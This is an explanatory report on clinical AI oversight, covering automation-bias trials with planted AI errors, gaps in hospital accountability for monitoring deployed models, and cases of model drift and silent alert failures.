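In routine care, nobody knows for certain which outputs are wrong, so researchers can't easily count the errors that clinicians miss. Experimenters get around this by planting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an influential example from before the spread of language models, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product.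 The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures don't transfer directly to a clinic, because the AI was simulated and a product that was wrong on 30% of images would probably not stay in use. It's unclear which way this biases the result. Frequent errors might have made the radiologists more wary, in which case they would have trusted a better product even more.

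Later trials used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint of a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively.

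The averages appear to cover all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably larger than 14 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But the trial was small and its cases were fictitious. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, and has more to lose by being wrong.

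*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study in conditions closer to a real visit. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses on screen and some without. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

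A doctor who agrees with wrong advice may have made the same mistake without it. The study addressed this by also running the assistant in the background of consultations where doctors couldn't see it. When its suggestion was wrong, these doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could see it. Only the difference of 17 points could be due to the assistant. With so few consultations, that difference was not statistically significant, so the result is consistent with some overreliance or none. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations, but the data are public and the reviewers who judged the diagnoses were blinded.

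A trial with real patients found no sign of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians whose patients had first used a chatbot with those of physicians whose patients had not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which the paper presents as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. This is useful evidence from everyday practice, but the comparison looked for a general change in the notes and did not test whether physicians noticed when the chatbot was wrong. It would have produced the same result if physicians had largely ignored the chatbot.

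### The argument against relying on vigilance

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue in a 2024 *JAMA* commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, that human vigilance is too unreliable to guarantee the safe use of AI. They recommend designing systems that make vigilance more effective. One reason for their doubt is vigilance decrement. According to a brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, clinicians who use a model that rarely errs may become less watchful and miss its few errors. The brief adds that people rely too heavily on automation particularly when they are short of time or have a heavy workload, conditions found in many clinics.

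Falling vigilance is no reason to prefer a worse scribe, as an invented example shows. Suppose one draft in 20 contains a serious error, and a clinician with 20 visits a day catches 80% of these errors. One signed note in 100 then still has a serious error. The vendor improves the scribe until only one draft in 1,000 has such an error, so the clinician sees one about every ten weeks, grows less alert and catches only 20%. Now eight signed notes in 10,000 contain a serious error, down from 100. Patients are much safer, even though the clinician catches a much smaller share of the errors. But if an update makes the scribe worse again, the hospital can't assume that the clinician will still catch most of them.

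Other critics are more concerned about fairness to clinicians. Toro-Tobon argues that the arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who already have little time or attention to spare. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports that Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors call the resulting burden "almost superhuman". The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Price's argument that careful oversight is least realistic in poorly funded settings, where care is most rushed. If he is right, case review protects patients least in those settings.

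Some executives who oversee hospital AI also doubt that people can review every output. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Michael Pfeffer, Stanford Health Care's chief information and digital officer, said at an April 2026 conference that keeping a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every instance. He expects that physicians, who increasingly trust AI, won't check every summary and citation. Sri Adusumalli, Penn Medicine's chief health information officer, said that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there aren't enough humans to do it.

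These are the opinions of two executives, not measurements, but both work at large academic systems with more staff for the task than most hospitals have. As an example of where a person remains essential, Pfeffer said that if AI detects that a patient is deteriorating from lack of fluids, a clinician still has to give the fluids. This is less convincing as a safeguard. It ensures that a person acts, but a nurse who starts a drip on the software's recommendation has not necessarily checked whether the recommendation was right.

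### Ways to strengthen the check

Supporters of case review can reply that clinicians check badly because the software and the working day make checking hard. If so, vendors could help by linking each statement in a draft to the transcript or chart passage it is based on. The evidence for such links is mostly indirect. People defer more when an output is hard to verify, so making verification easier should help. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that displaying a rationale for an AI decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. Links could have the same effect if clinicians treat them as proof without opening them. They also can't reveal omissions, because they are attached only to statements that appear in the draft.

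Another remedy is a forced check, in which the software won't let clinicians sign until they confirm certain high-risk items, such as each new drug and dose. The closest test used a warning rather than a compulsory stop. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for the advice on each case. Three other language models produced the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

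The benefit is encouraging, but its size is uncertain, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The warning works only when the other models detect the error. If they all make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light beside wrong advice, which may be worse than no light. A compulsory stop would avoid that problem, but clinicians who face it 50 times a day may learn to click through it. Hospitals would probably do best to reserve it for a few items and measure how often it leads to a correction.

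Training is easier to introduce, and Price recommends it along with onboarding and monitoring, but the Pakistani trial shows that it isn't enough. Flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of instruction that included critical evaluation of AI output. Because every participant was trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The smaller losses among Dratsch's most experienced radiologists suggest that knowledge of the medical task, which hospitals can't supply in a course on AI, gives some protection.

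Clinicians could also concentrate on the outputs that can do the most harm. Price proposes that hospitals define clear and limited roles for clinicians who oversee AI, so that oversight doesn't compromise their other work. The riskiest scribe notes are hard to pick out, because a serious error can appear in a routine note. One draft at UC Davis wrongly told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin. A hospital that exempted minor complaints from careful review would have missed it. It would be safer for clinicians to check the drugs, doses, diagnoses and follow-up tests in every note and skim the rest. They would also have to check separately for omissions.

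In the longer term, Price wants regulators and medical organisations to evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant clinician oversight. This would spare clinicians a task they do poorly. It would also remove the last check before a wrong output reaches the patient, so evaluation would have to continue after approval, while the systems are in use.

The best argument for keeping case review is that the clinician knows things no one else does. The clinicians at Irvine described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient, and one that included a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it. An outside auditor with only the transcript might not have known who was speaking. Clinicians also know how sure they were of a diagnosis. One said that the scribe turned "possibly this" into a definite diagnosis. An auditor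 could find that error in a recording, but if the clinician never voiced the doubt, only the clinician can add it to the note.

This argument is much weaker for a sepsis score or a marked CT scan, which another specialist with the same data could check at least as well. For these outputs, the clinician's knowledge of the patient helps mainly when it conflicts with the output. Clinicians also may not use what they know. The radiologists in the mammography study could rate most images correctly, yet many followed the suggestion when it was wrong.

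### Patterns that no single clinician sees

Even if every clinician caught every error, none of them could see a change in the scribe's overall error rate, as the earlier example of wrong drug names showed. Each correction also fixes one note but not the software. Someone who pooled the corrections might find many clinicians correcting the same misheard drug name, an error that probably has a single cause the vendor could eliminate.

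A clinician who checks every note for errors can still miss a pattern that appears only across many visits. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* examined more than 20,000 annual check-ups, roughly 5,000 of them with an AI scribe. Notes from the AI-scribe visits recorded more neuropsychiatric symptoms than notes from visits with a human scribe or none, but the AI-scribe visits were less likely to include treatment or another intervention for depression. The scribe may not be the cause, since the doctors who chose to use it, or their patients, may have differed from the others. All of the notes could have been accurate, and a doctor who checked each one would then have had no reason to suspect a problem.

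A clinician who uses only one product also can't see how it differs from others. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared words that express doubt, such as "likely", in AI drafts and the final notes. Where clinicians replaced the scribe's wording, they added such words more often than they removed them, which fits the complaint at Irvine about overconfident drafts. The extent of the change differed significantly between vendors. The comparison did not adjust for differences in the patients, so it can't establish that one vendor's scribe is more overconfident than another's, but a hospital could ask its vendor about this.

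It is technically possible to collect clinicians' corrections on a large scale. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) used drafts and final versions of 71,173 note sections from 34,726 visits over 17 months, all preserved by the health record's audit trail at Irvine. The 241 clinicians had about 144 visits each on average, so the average clinician saw less than half a percent of the total.

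Such collections are still uncommon. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that little research has compared real drafts with the notes clinicians signed. At Davis, the vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 of the 7,545 individual notes because of technical problems. The hospital also asked each physician to rate 20 drafts. Most rated fewer, even though they were reminded repeatedly and a rating took a median of only 38 seconds to enter. If volunteers in a two-month pilot didn't finish their ratings, a hospital can't expect busy clinicians to report errors reliably for years unless someone asks for the reports and reads them.

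Pooled data can show where case review is failing. Leeds Teaching Hospitals' *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* describes a pilot of software that monitors image-reading AI while radiologists regularly compare their own readings with the AI's outputs. The pilot found that clinicians at one site accepted the outputs with too little scrutiny more often than clinicians elsewhere. The account was written by the chief executive of the company that makes the monitoring software and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of the size of the difference. But the clinicians at that site could hardly have discovered the difference from their own cases, because they needed to know how often colleagues elsewhere disagreed with the same AI.

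## Why no one is assigned to review after go-live

A comparison between sites, like the one in the Leeds pilot, happens only if someone has the job of making it. That person needs knowledge of the system, a budget and authority. A hospital usually has people with each of these while it is buying and installing a system, but they are often different people, and many have moved on by the time the system is in routine use.

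### From purchase to routine use

Suppose a hospital buys software that flags bleeding on head CT scans. Such a project commonly runs through six steps:

| Step | Who knows the system | Who pays | Who has authority | What can lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The vendor, and a radiologist who wants the tool | A purchasing budget or outside grant | Procurement staff and an approval committee | The committee's attention, once it approves the tool |
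| Local testing | The radiologists or physicists who run the test | Often no one, because volunteers do the work | The committee, which can still refuse | The test scans and baseline results, if no one keeps them |
| Launch | The implementation team | The project budget | The project lead | Plans for later checks, under pressure to start on time |
| Support period | The implementation team and the vendor's support staff | The project budget | The project lead | Interest in accuracy, once complaints die down |
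| Project closure | The departing team | No one, once the project budget ends | The department and hospital IT | Any duty that the handover documents leave out |
| Routine use | Users, each from their own cases | The department or IT, for the licence and technical support | The department can stop using the tool, but only the vendor can change the model | Review of the outputs as a whole |

Much of the evidence on these steps comes from radiology, which adopted AI early. *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people from 15 institutions, with 11 interviewees in the US and 11 in the UK. Most were radiologists or the physicists and other scientists who work with them. Sixteen had helped to govern AI in a hospital, a professional society or a regulator.

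A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, but at that point it may know little about how the tool will perform on its own patients. One British radiologist said procurement rules gave no way to try each tool on local scans, so buyers had to score the evidence vendors sent them. A clinical scientist described a radiologist who thought a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European legal requirements, meant the tool would work on the hospital's own data. Funding may also cover the purchase but not the work that follows it. The British government has paid for AI in NHS hospitals through central funds, but interviewees said the quality of local governance still depended on each hospital's resources.

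In local testing, some hospitals run the software in "shadow mode", where it processes real scans in the background but no one acts on the results. Several interviewees said that manufacturers were reluctant to offer trial periods. A good test gives later reviewers the baseline they need. If the software misses 5% of bleeds during testing and 10% two years later, a reviewer can tell that something has changed. Hospitals sometimes rely on medical students or trainee doctors for governance work, and may lose track of how these people ran the test when they leave.

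During launch and the support period, problems get quick attention because the implementation team is still there and has a budget. But the team usually has to show only that the software runs and that staff use it, and a later fall in accuracy wouldn't affect either. Preparing for launch can also leave people unwilling to do more. One British interviewee said that so much work goes into the initial governance problems that surveillance after deployment becomes "an afterthought".

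The job of reviewing outputs is probably easiest for hospitals to overlook when the project closes, because nothing stops working if no one does it. The handover document can record that staff are trained, faults are fixed and IT has taken over support, without naming anyone to check accuracy. Researchers have published little about this step, so it is unclear how often hospitals leave the job unassigned.

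By the time AI is in routine use, a hospital may have adopted several tools one at a time, none of which seemed important enough to need a new post. A US radiologist called this a "slow boil" and said departments realised they had five tools and weren't really tracking quality for any of them. Central committees can ask departments to do the tracking, but the interviewee who called surveillance an afterthought said departments were taken aback by requests for monthly reports. Committees also hesitate to press too hard. One American member worried that colleagues would bypass a committee that said no too forcefully.

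### Why each group looks to another

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 people for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025): ten clinical informaticists (specialists in the use of data and software in care), five experts in law or ethics, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Nearly all of them discussed drift or problems caused by poor data and modelling. Yet the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals. They call this a responsibility vacuum, in which many professions help introduce AI but none claims the work of maintaining it.

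Most of the monitoring that participants described was improvised. A chief medical informatics officer said that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, so it began by asking for a check at least once a year. Another informaticist's team calculated drift and retrained models that moved outside set limits. But participants who described ideal procedures also called them "pie in the sky". A computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. As far as the account shows, this was ordinary laboratory software, which suggests that the lack of monitoring predates AI.

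When asked who should do the monitoring, participants often named someone else. One computer scientist doubted that machine learning researchers should have to make sure deployment goes well, because people already expect them to understand too many other fields. The same person considered hospital IT but thought its staff were overwhelmed by old software. No existing job seemed a natural fit, so hospitals might have to create a new, well-paid one. In another comment, a computer scientist said IT departments are too busy "keeping the lights on" to recalibrate models.

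The objection to using clinicians as reviewers came mainly from a legal expert, who compared relying on the physician's check to playing football with only a goalkeeper. Owens and colleagues agree that clinicians often lack the modelling knowledge and the time.

Only the computer scientist declined the work on behalf of their own profession. The study quotes no IT worker or clinician refusing it, and its list of job roles has no category for IT staff. An IT manager might have said that the department could do the work with two more analysts. The interviews therefore show that colleagues expect that IT staff and clinicians could not do the job, which is weaker evidence than a refusal from the groups themselves.

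Even a hospital that assigns someone to review may not keep that person. One informaticist described hiring junior engineers because the university couldn't afford anyone else, training them, and then losing them to better-paid work. Each time someone leaves, the team can lose knowledge of why it chose an alert threshold or which data feed tends to fail.

Radiologists can compare the software's answer with their own, which might make them better placed to review it. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the US, for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. The most common method was comparing the AI's results on past scans with the radiologists' reports by hand. Ten of the 16 weren't monitoring AI at the time, largely because their projects were still in early evaluation, so most of the manual comparison the interviewees described was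 testing before go-live. Only one described using software to extract diagnoses from the written reports so that the comparison could cover large numbers of scans.

These radiologists generally thought the vendor and the healthcare provider should share responsibility for monitoring. Several thought the provider should take more of it, and one said vendors shouldn't "mark their own homework". In practice, each side could be waiting for the other to act. One radiologist said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback. Another said the biggest challenge was getting agreement on what data the hospital could share, and a vendor can't monitor accuracy without data. A third had done the monitoring voluntarily, without pay or recognised time.

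Some departments give radiologists a button to record whether they agree with the AI. One participant objected that this isn't monitoring, because only some people click, and they tend to record the errors. Like the voluntary feedback from Nabla's users, these clicks can't give an overall error rate.

Almost all the interviewees in the study by Ganesh and colleagues held the clinician who used the AI responsible for the patient's outcome, but they were unsure who should evaluate the AI's performance over time. Some suggested individual departments, and others a national body or an independent third party. A British clinical scientist saw little point in working out how to evaluate performance until people agreed who was responsible for it. A radiologist at a non-academic US hospital said the hospital trusted vendors to report performance because it lacked the resources to do otherwise.

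All three samples are small and consist largely of people with an interest in AI, which probably biases the findings in two directions. People who study or govern AI are more likely than others to notice missing oversight and complain about it. But many of them work at academic hospitals, which have more specialists than most, and if monitoring is improvised there, it's unlikely to be better in a small rural hospital. Chow worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the 16 participants, which may have affected what they told him about vendors.

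### What hospitals told the federal survey

National figures look much better. The American Hospital Association's 2024 survey asked hospitals with predictive AI what share of their models had gone through evaluation or monitoring after implementation. According to ASTP/ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, which funded the survey, 79% reported doing this for at least a few models. Only 3% said that no one was accountable for evaluating models, and 74% named more than one accountable person or group:

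| Accountable for evaluating predictive models | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A clinical decision support committee or similar | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |

The 79% combines the 58% of hospitals that monitored all or most of their models with the 20% that monitored only some or a few, and the total differs because of rounding. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports what appears to be the same result, that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after implementation, and presents it as a systemic failure. Either figure alone would give a very different impression of how common monitoring is.

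Another 18% of hospitals answered "don't know", while only about 3% said they monitored none of their models. The chief information officer typically answers for the hospital. A department could still be monitoring a model without that officer's knowledge, but then any findings probably aren't reaching the executive who deals with the vendor.

The survey and the interviews can both be accurate because they covered different things. For example, a hospital might have ten predictive models, and an analyst might have checked the sepsis model once, six months after launch, and then left. The chief information officer could truthfully report monitoring "few" models, which would place the hospital among the 79%. The officer could also tick three accountable groups: the committee that approved the models, the department heads and the chief information officer. But if an interviewer asked who looked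 at the outputs last month, the truthful answer would be that no one did.

The question about who is accountable for "evaluating models" is also broad. It doesn't separate approval before purchase from review afterwards, and it covers the hospital or its parent system, so a committee at a distant head office counts. The answer "department leaders" may refer to dozens of people, and the duty may not be in any of their job descriptions.

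Several groups can share accountability effectively if each has a different task and knows what the others are doing. ASTP/ONC compares the arrangement to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence for quantitative models. The survey didn't cover how hospitals divide the work, so its results can't distinguish such a system from one in which a committee, a department head and an executive each assume that another is checking. It is also unclear whether these groups can get access to the records. IT staff probably have the best access to logs, but hospitals named them least often.

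Self-reporting probably makes the figures somewhat too high, since executives have a reason to describe their own hospital's oversight generously. The 51% response rate adds more uncertainty. ASTP/ONC weighted the answers for differences in size, ownership, region and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for well-run hospitals being more willing to answer. If non-responding hospitals used predictive AI as often as the others but monitored none of it, the true share would be about 40% instead of 79%, though it is very unlikely to be that low.

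The monitoring question also covered only predictive models. It left out scribes and other generative AI, much of which hospitals adopted after the survey.

Newer surveys cover AI governance in general, with less detail on monitoring. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes a survey of health-system finance executives from the second quarter of 2025, in which 70% reported some kind of AI governance process but only 18% reported a mature AI programme. A governance process may involve only approving purchases. The 2024 figures therefore still appear to be the best national evidence on monitoring, although the American Hospital Association is surveying hospitals about AI again in 2026.

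### The Veterans Affairs finding

Official inspectors can examine documents and question several offices about the same system, which a survey can't do. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for veterans, lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. In January 2026 its watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, issued a short memorandum on these tools titled *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

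The inspectors concluded from interviews that the health system had no "formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve risks" from generative AI. Two officials led the AI work through an informal collaboration. One headed the National AI Institute, which reportedly had three staff, and the other was the chief AI officer in the IT department. Their teams introduced the chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety. The preliminary memorandum made no recommendations and reported no case of harm. It is evidence that oversight was missing, but it doesn't measure how often the tools made mistakes.

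The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, in June 2026. VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work, so the inspectors looked instead at an app in which staff shared their prompts. They classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. VA also could not identify which records staff had written with AI, so a reviewer who suspected a problem couldn't find the affected notes.

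The inspectors then searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the system's list of causes had no AI category. The patient safety centre's AI lead also explained that a safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient without identifying the tool's role. A wrong dose copied from an AI summary would then appear as a medication error.

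VA classified its ambient scribe, then in a pilot, as "high-impact", which under federal policy required testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring and additional human oversight. It did not classify the chat tools that way, although many of the shared prompts were for similar work. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool produces new text that can go into a patient's record.

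Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) quotes a VA spokesperson saying that deployed high-impact uses are "continuously monitored". The inventory lists 215 high-impact uses. Even if VA does monitor all the deployed ones, the statement doesn't cover tools that VA has put in another category.

VA has begun to address the problem. After the January memorandum, it added a patient safety representative to an AI committee and planned an AI category for incident reports. John Bartrum, then head of the health system, accepted two of the three recommendations in the June report and agreed in principle with the third, that VA define permitted clinical uses and who oversees them. VA aims to complete all three by April 2027. FedScoop's *VA patient system wrongly deemed ‘low risk’, watchdog says* (2026) reports that Bartrum has since left the agency,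 so his successor must carry out the plan.

### Strategic ignorance or lack of means

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of governance frameworks, found that 16 of 19 emphasised maintenance and monitoring. Owens and colleagues attribute the gap between this guidance and what hospitals do partly to strategic ignorance, an idea they take from the sociologist Linsey McGoey. It means that an institution avoids learning something because the knowledge could harm it. For example, a hospital can say it didn't know about the cases its sepsis model misses if it never measures them. If it does measure them, it may have to repair or withdraw the model, and the measurements could be used against it in court.

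The incentive to avoid bad news is plausible, but the interviews provide only indirect evidence that hospitals act on it. Participants said that people know about bias and drift but press ahead because they don't want to be "left behind". This shows that hospitals put speed first, but they could do so without wanting to avoid bad news. No participant quoted in the study describes a hospital that turned down monitoring for fear of what it might find. Ganesh and colleagues provide somewhat more direct evidence. Some of their interviewees said that worries about liability and reputation could discourage hospitals from sharing performance data. However, hospitals must collect the data before they can refuse to share them, so this doesn't show that they avoid monitoring.

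There is more direct evidence that hospitals lack money, staff and tools. The radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed complained most often about a lack of time and resources. In a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders, the median hospital gave AI governance and safety 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety (Advisory Board, 2025). The median was 6.8% in large health systems and 2.3% in small hospitals. These figures come from a market-research firm, and they don't show why the share is small. Hospitals choose how to divide their budgets, so they may be unable to afford more, or they may not want to know more about their AI.

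The differences between hospitals in the federal survey are more useful. These percentages appear to count hospitals that monitored all or most of their predictive models in 2024:

| Type of hospital | Share monitoring | Comparison group | Share monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38% | Part of a multi-hospital system | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 53% | Over 400 beds | 65% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 47% | All others | 61% |
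| Using other health record vendors | 49% | Using the market-leading vendor | 63% |
| Non-profit | 56% | For-profit | 81% |

Most of this fits the resources explanation. Hospitals that can share specialists across a system monitor more, as do those with the leading record software, perhaps because it includes better monitoring tools. If resources were the whole explanation, nearly all of the largest hospitals should be monitoring most of their models, but about a third did not report doing so. The for-profit figure fits poorly with a simple version of strategic ignorance, in which hospitals with the strongest financial motives would look least. It may reflect central policies at a few large chains, or for-profit hospitals may describe their monitoring more generously.

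VA's experience suggests that neither explanation is complete. Staffing was a real limit, since a three-person institute could hardly have reviewed a national health system's use of chat tools. Yet VA put safeguards around its scribe once it had classified the scribe as high-impact. Adding a patient safety expert to a committee also takes few resources, and VA did it only after the inspectors raised concerns. A VA leader gave the inspectors another reason for the light oversight: the guidance was to minimise bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This openly chosen policy left the checking to individual clinicians, and it could explain the light oversight even if no one was trying to avoid finding bad results.

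Researchers could get better evidence by offering hospitals what they say they lack. They could randomly choose half of a group of hospitals and offer each a free analyst and monitoring software for a year, with the results going only to the hospital. If money and staff are the main obstacle, most hospitals should accept and act on what the analyst finds. If strategic ignorance matters more, many should decline, limit the analyst to harmless measures such as usage, or avoid written findings. A second group could receive the same offer with legal protection for the results. If far more hospitals in that group accepted, that would suggest fear of liability had been holding hospitals back.

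Existing hospital records could help explain why no one is assigned to review. Many hospitals already measure how much time an AI scribe saves, to see whether it's worth the licence fee. If a hospital has the analysts and data for that but has never sampled the same notes for errors, a general lack of staff is a poor explanation. Budget requests would also help if they show whether the hospital turned down review because of its cost or because a lawyer advised against creating a record of the results.

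## How errors build up when outputs go unreviewed

When review is no one's job, a fault can continue until somebody happens to notice it. The number of wrong outputs that get through in the meantime depends on four quantities:

uncaught errors = outputs per week × error rate × share missed by case review × weeks until detection

Suppose that a hospital's AI scribe drafts 5,000 notes a week, that 1% of the drafts contain a serious error, and that clinicians catch 60% of those errors. Clinicians then correct 30 of the 50 seriously wrong drafts each week and sign the other 20. If an update raises the error rate to 2% and clinicians still catch 60%, they sign 40 wrong notes a week. If no one notices the change for 26 weeks, the update adds 20 × 26 = 520 wrong notes to the 520 that clinicians would have signed anyway.

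The formula multiplies its terms, so halving any one of them halves the total. The vendor largely controls the error rate, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that clinicians won't easily catch many more errors. Detection time can vary much more. A hospital that noticed the update after two weeks, perhaps by sampling notes, would have 40 extra wrong notes instead of 520, with the same software and clinicians.

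The formula holds only if each term stays constant, which is rarely true. If the error rate climbed steadily from 1% to 2% over the 26 weeks, there would be about 260 extra wrong notes. But a slow rise is harder to notice, so it might continue for much longer.

### Drift

Drift can change a model's error rate without any change to the software, and without making the model's scores look less confident. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter on AI in academic medical centres, distinguishes covariate drift, in which a model's inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. An ageing patient population causes covariate drift. A new treatment that lets patients with the same blood results live longer causes concept drift in a model that predicts death.

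The University of Pennsylvania's health system has used a model since January 2019 to estimate which cancer outpatients will die within 180 days. When the risk is 10% or more, the system prompts the clinician to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, a 2022 preprint by Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, compared the model's performance before COVID-19 and from June to December 2020. The false-negative rate, the share of cases ending in death that the model failed to flag, rose from 41.0% to 57.5%.

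Overall mortality was similar in the two periods, so patients had not become healthier. But they had more remote visits and fewer blood tests, and the share of visits with no laboratory tests beforehand rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the model gave visits without prior tests an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the others. A low score made sense before the pandemic, when a patient without recent tests was probably healthier, but during the pandemic the patient might have skipped tests to stay at home.

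A routine check revealed the decline, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. The article cites a 2022 study for a loss of 7 percentage points, so the size of the decline seems to depend on which version of the analysis or which measure is used. Parikh told the outlet that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt the conversation. The preprint appeared in March 2022, more than a year after the period it covers, although the hospital may have known earlier.

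A larger example comes from Veterans Affairs, which scores more than 5 million veterans for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with the patients' outcomes. Among veterans in the top tenth of risk, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which corresponded to about 18,000 more false positives. Performance hardly changed before the pandemic.

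Most of that fall can be explained by there being fewer admissions and deaths to find, rather than by the model getting worse at ranking patients. The threshold always flags the top tenth, while the share of all veterans with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. A model that ranked veterans exactly as well as before would have shown nearly the same loss. The fall still affects users. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Parikh said that false positives among high-risk veterans receiving palliative care had risen from 61% to 69%. VA uses that high-risk group to measure the quality of its care, so the measure had become less reliable too.

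A hospital can also miss drift if it tracks the wrong statistic. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes models that predict death after surgery, which happens to about 1% of patients. In some of these models, the AUC barely changed during the pandemic, but the trade-off between identifying patients who would die and avoiding false alarms became much worse.

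### Silent failure after a change to codes or data

A change to a code or a data feed can disable a tool in a day. The most detailed record of such failures is *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of four alert faults in the in-house record software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alerts used fixed rules, not AI, but a predictive model that reads the same record depends on the same codes and feeds.

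| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing alerts | By chance, when an investigator demonstrated the software |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking status, apparently by accident | 850 days between 2009 and 2011 | 176,708 missing alerts | Researchers graphed all 201 active alerts after this one had resumed |
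| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users reported it immediately |
| Anti-clotting drugs for patients with heart disease | A drug classification service failed after a server restart | 19 days in 2012 | 69,592 extra alerts | Users reported it almost immediately |

Users quickly noticed extra alerts but did not notice missing ones for years. After the upgrade, alerts for a mammogram and a Pap smear appeared in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy, an obvious error to any clinician. When the thyroid reminder failed to appear, the screen looked the same as it would for a patient who didn't need the test.

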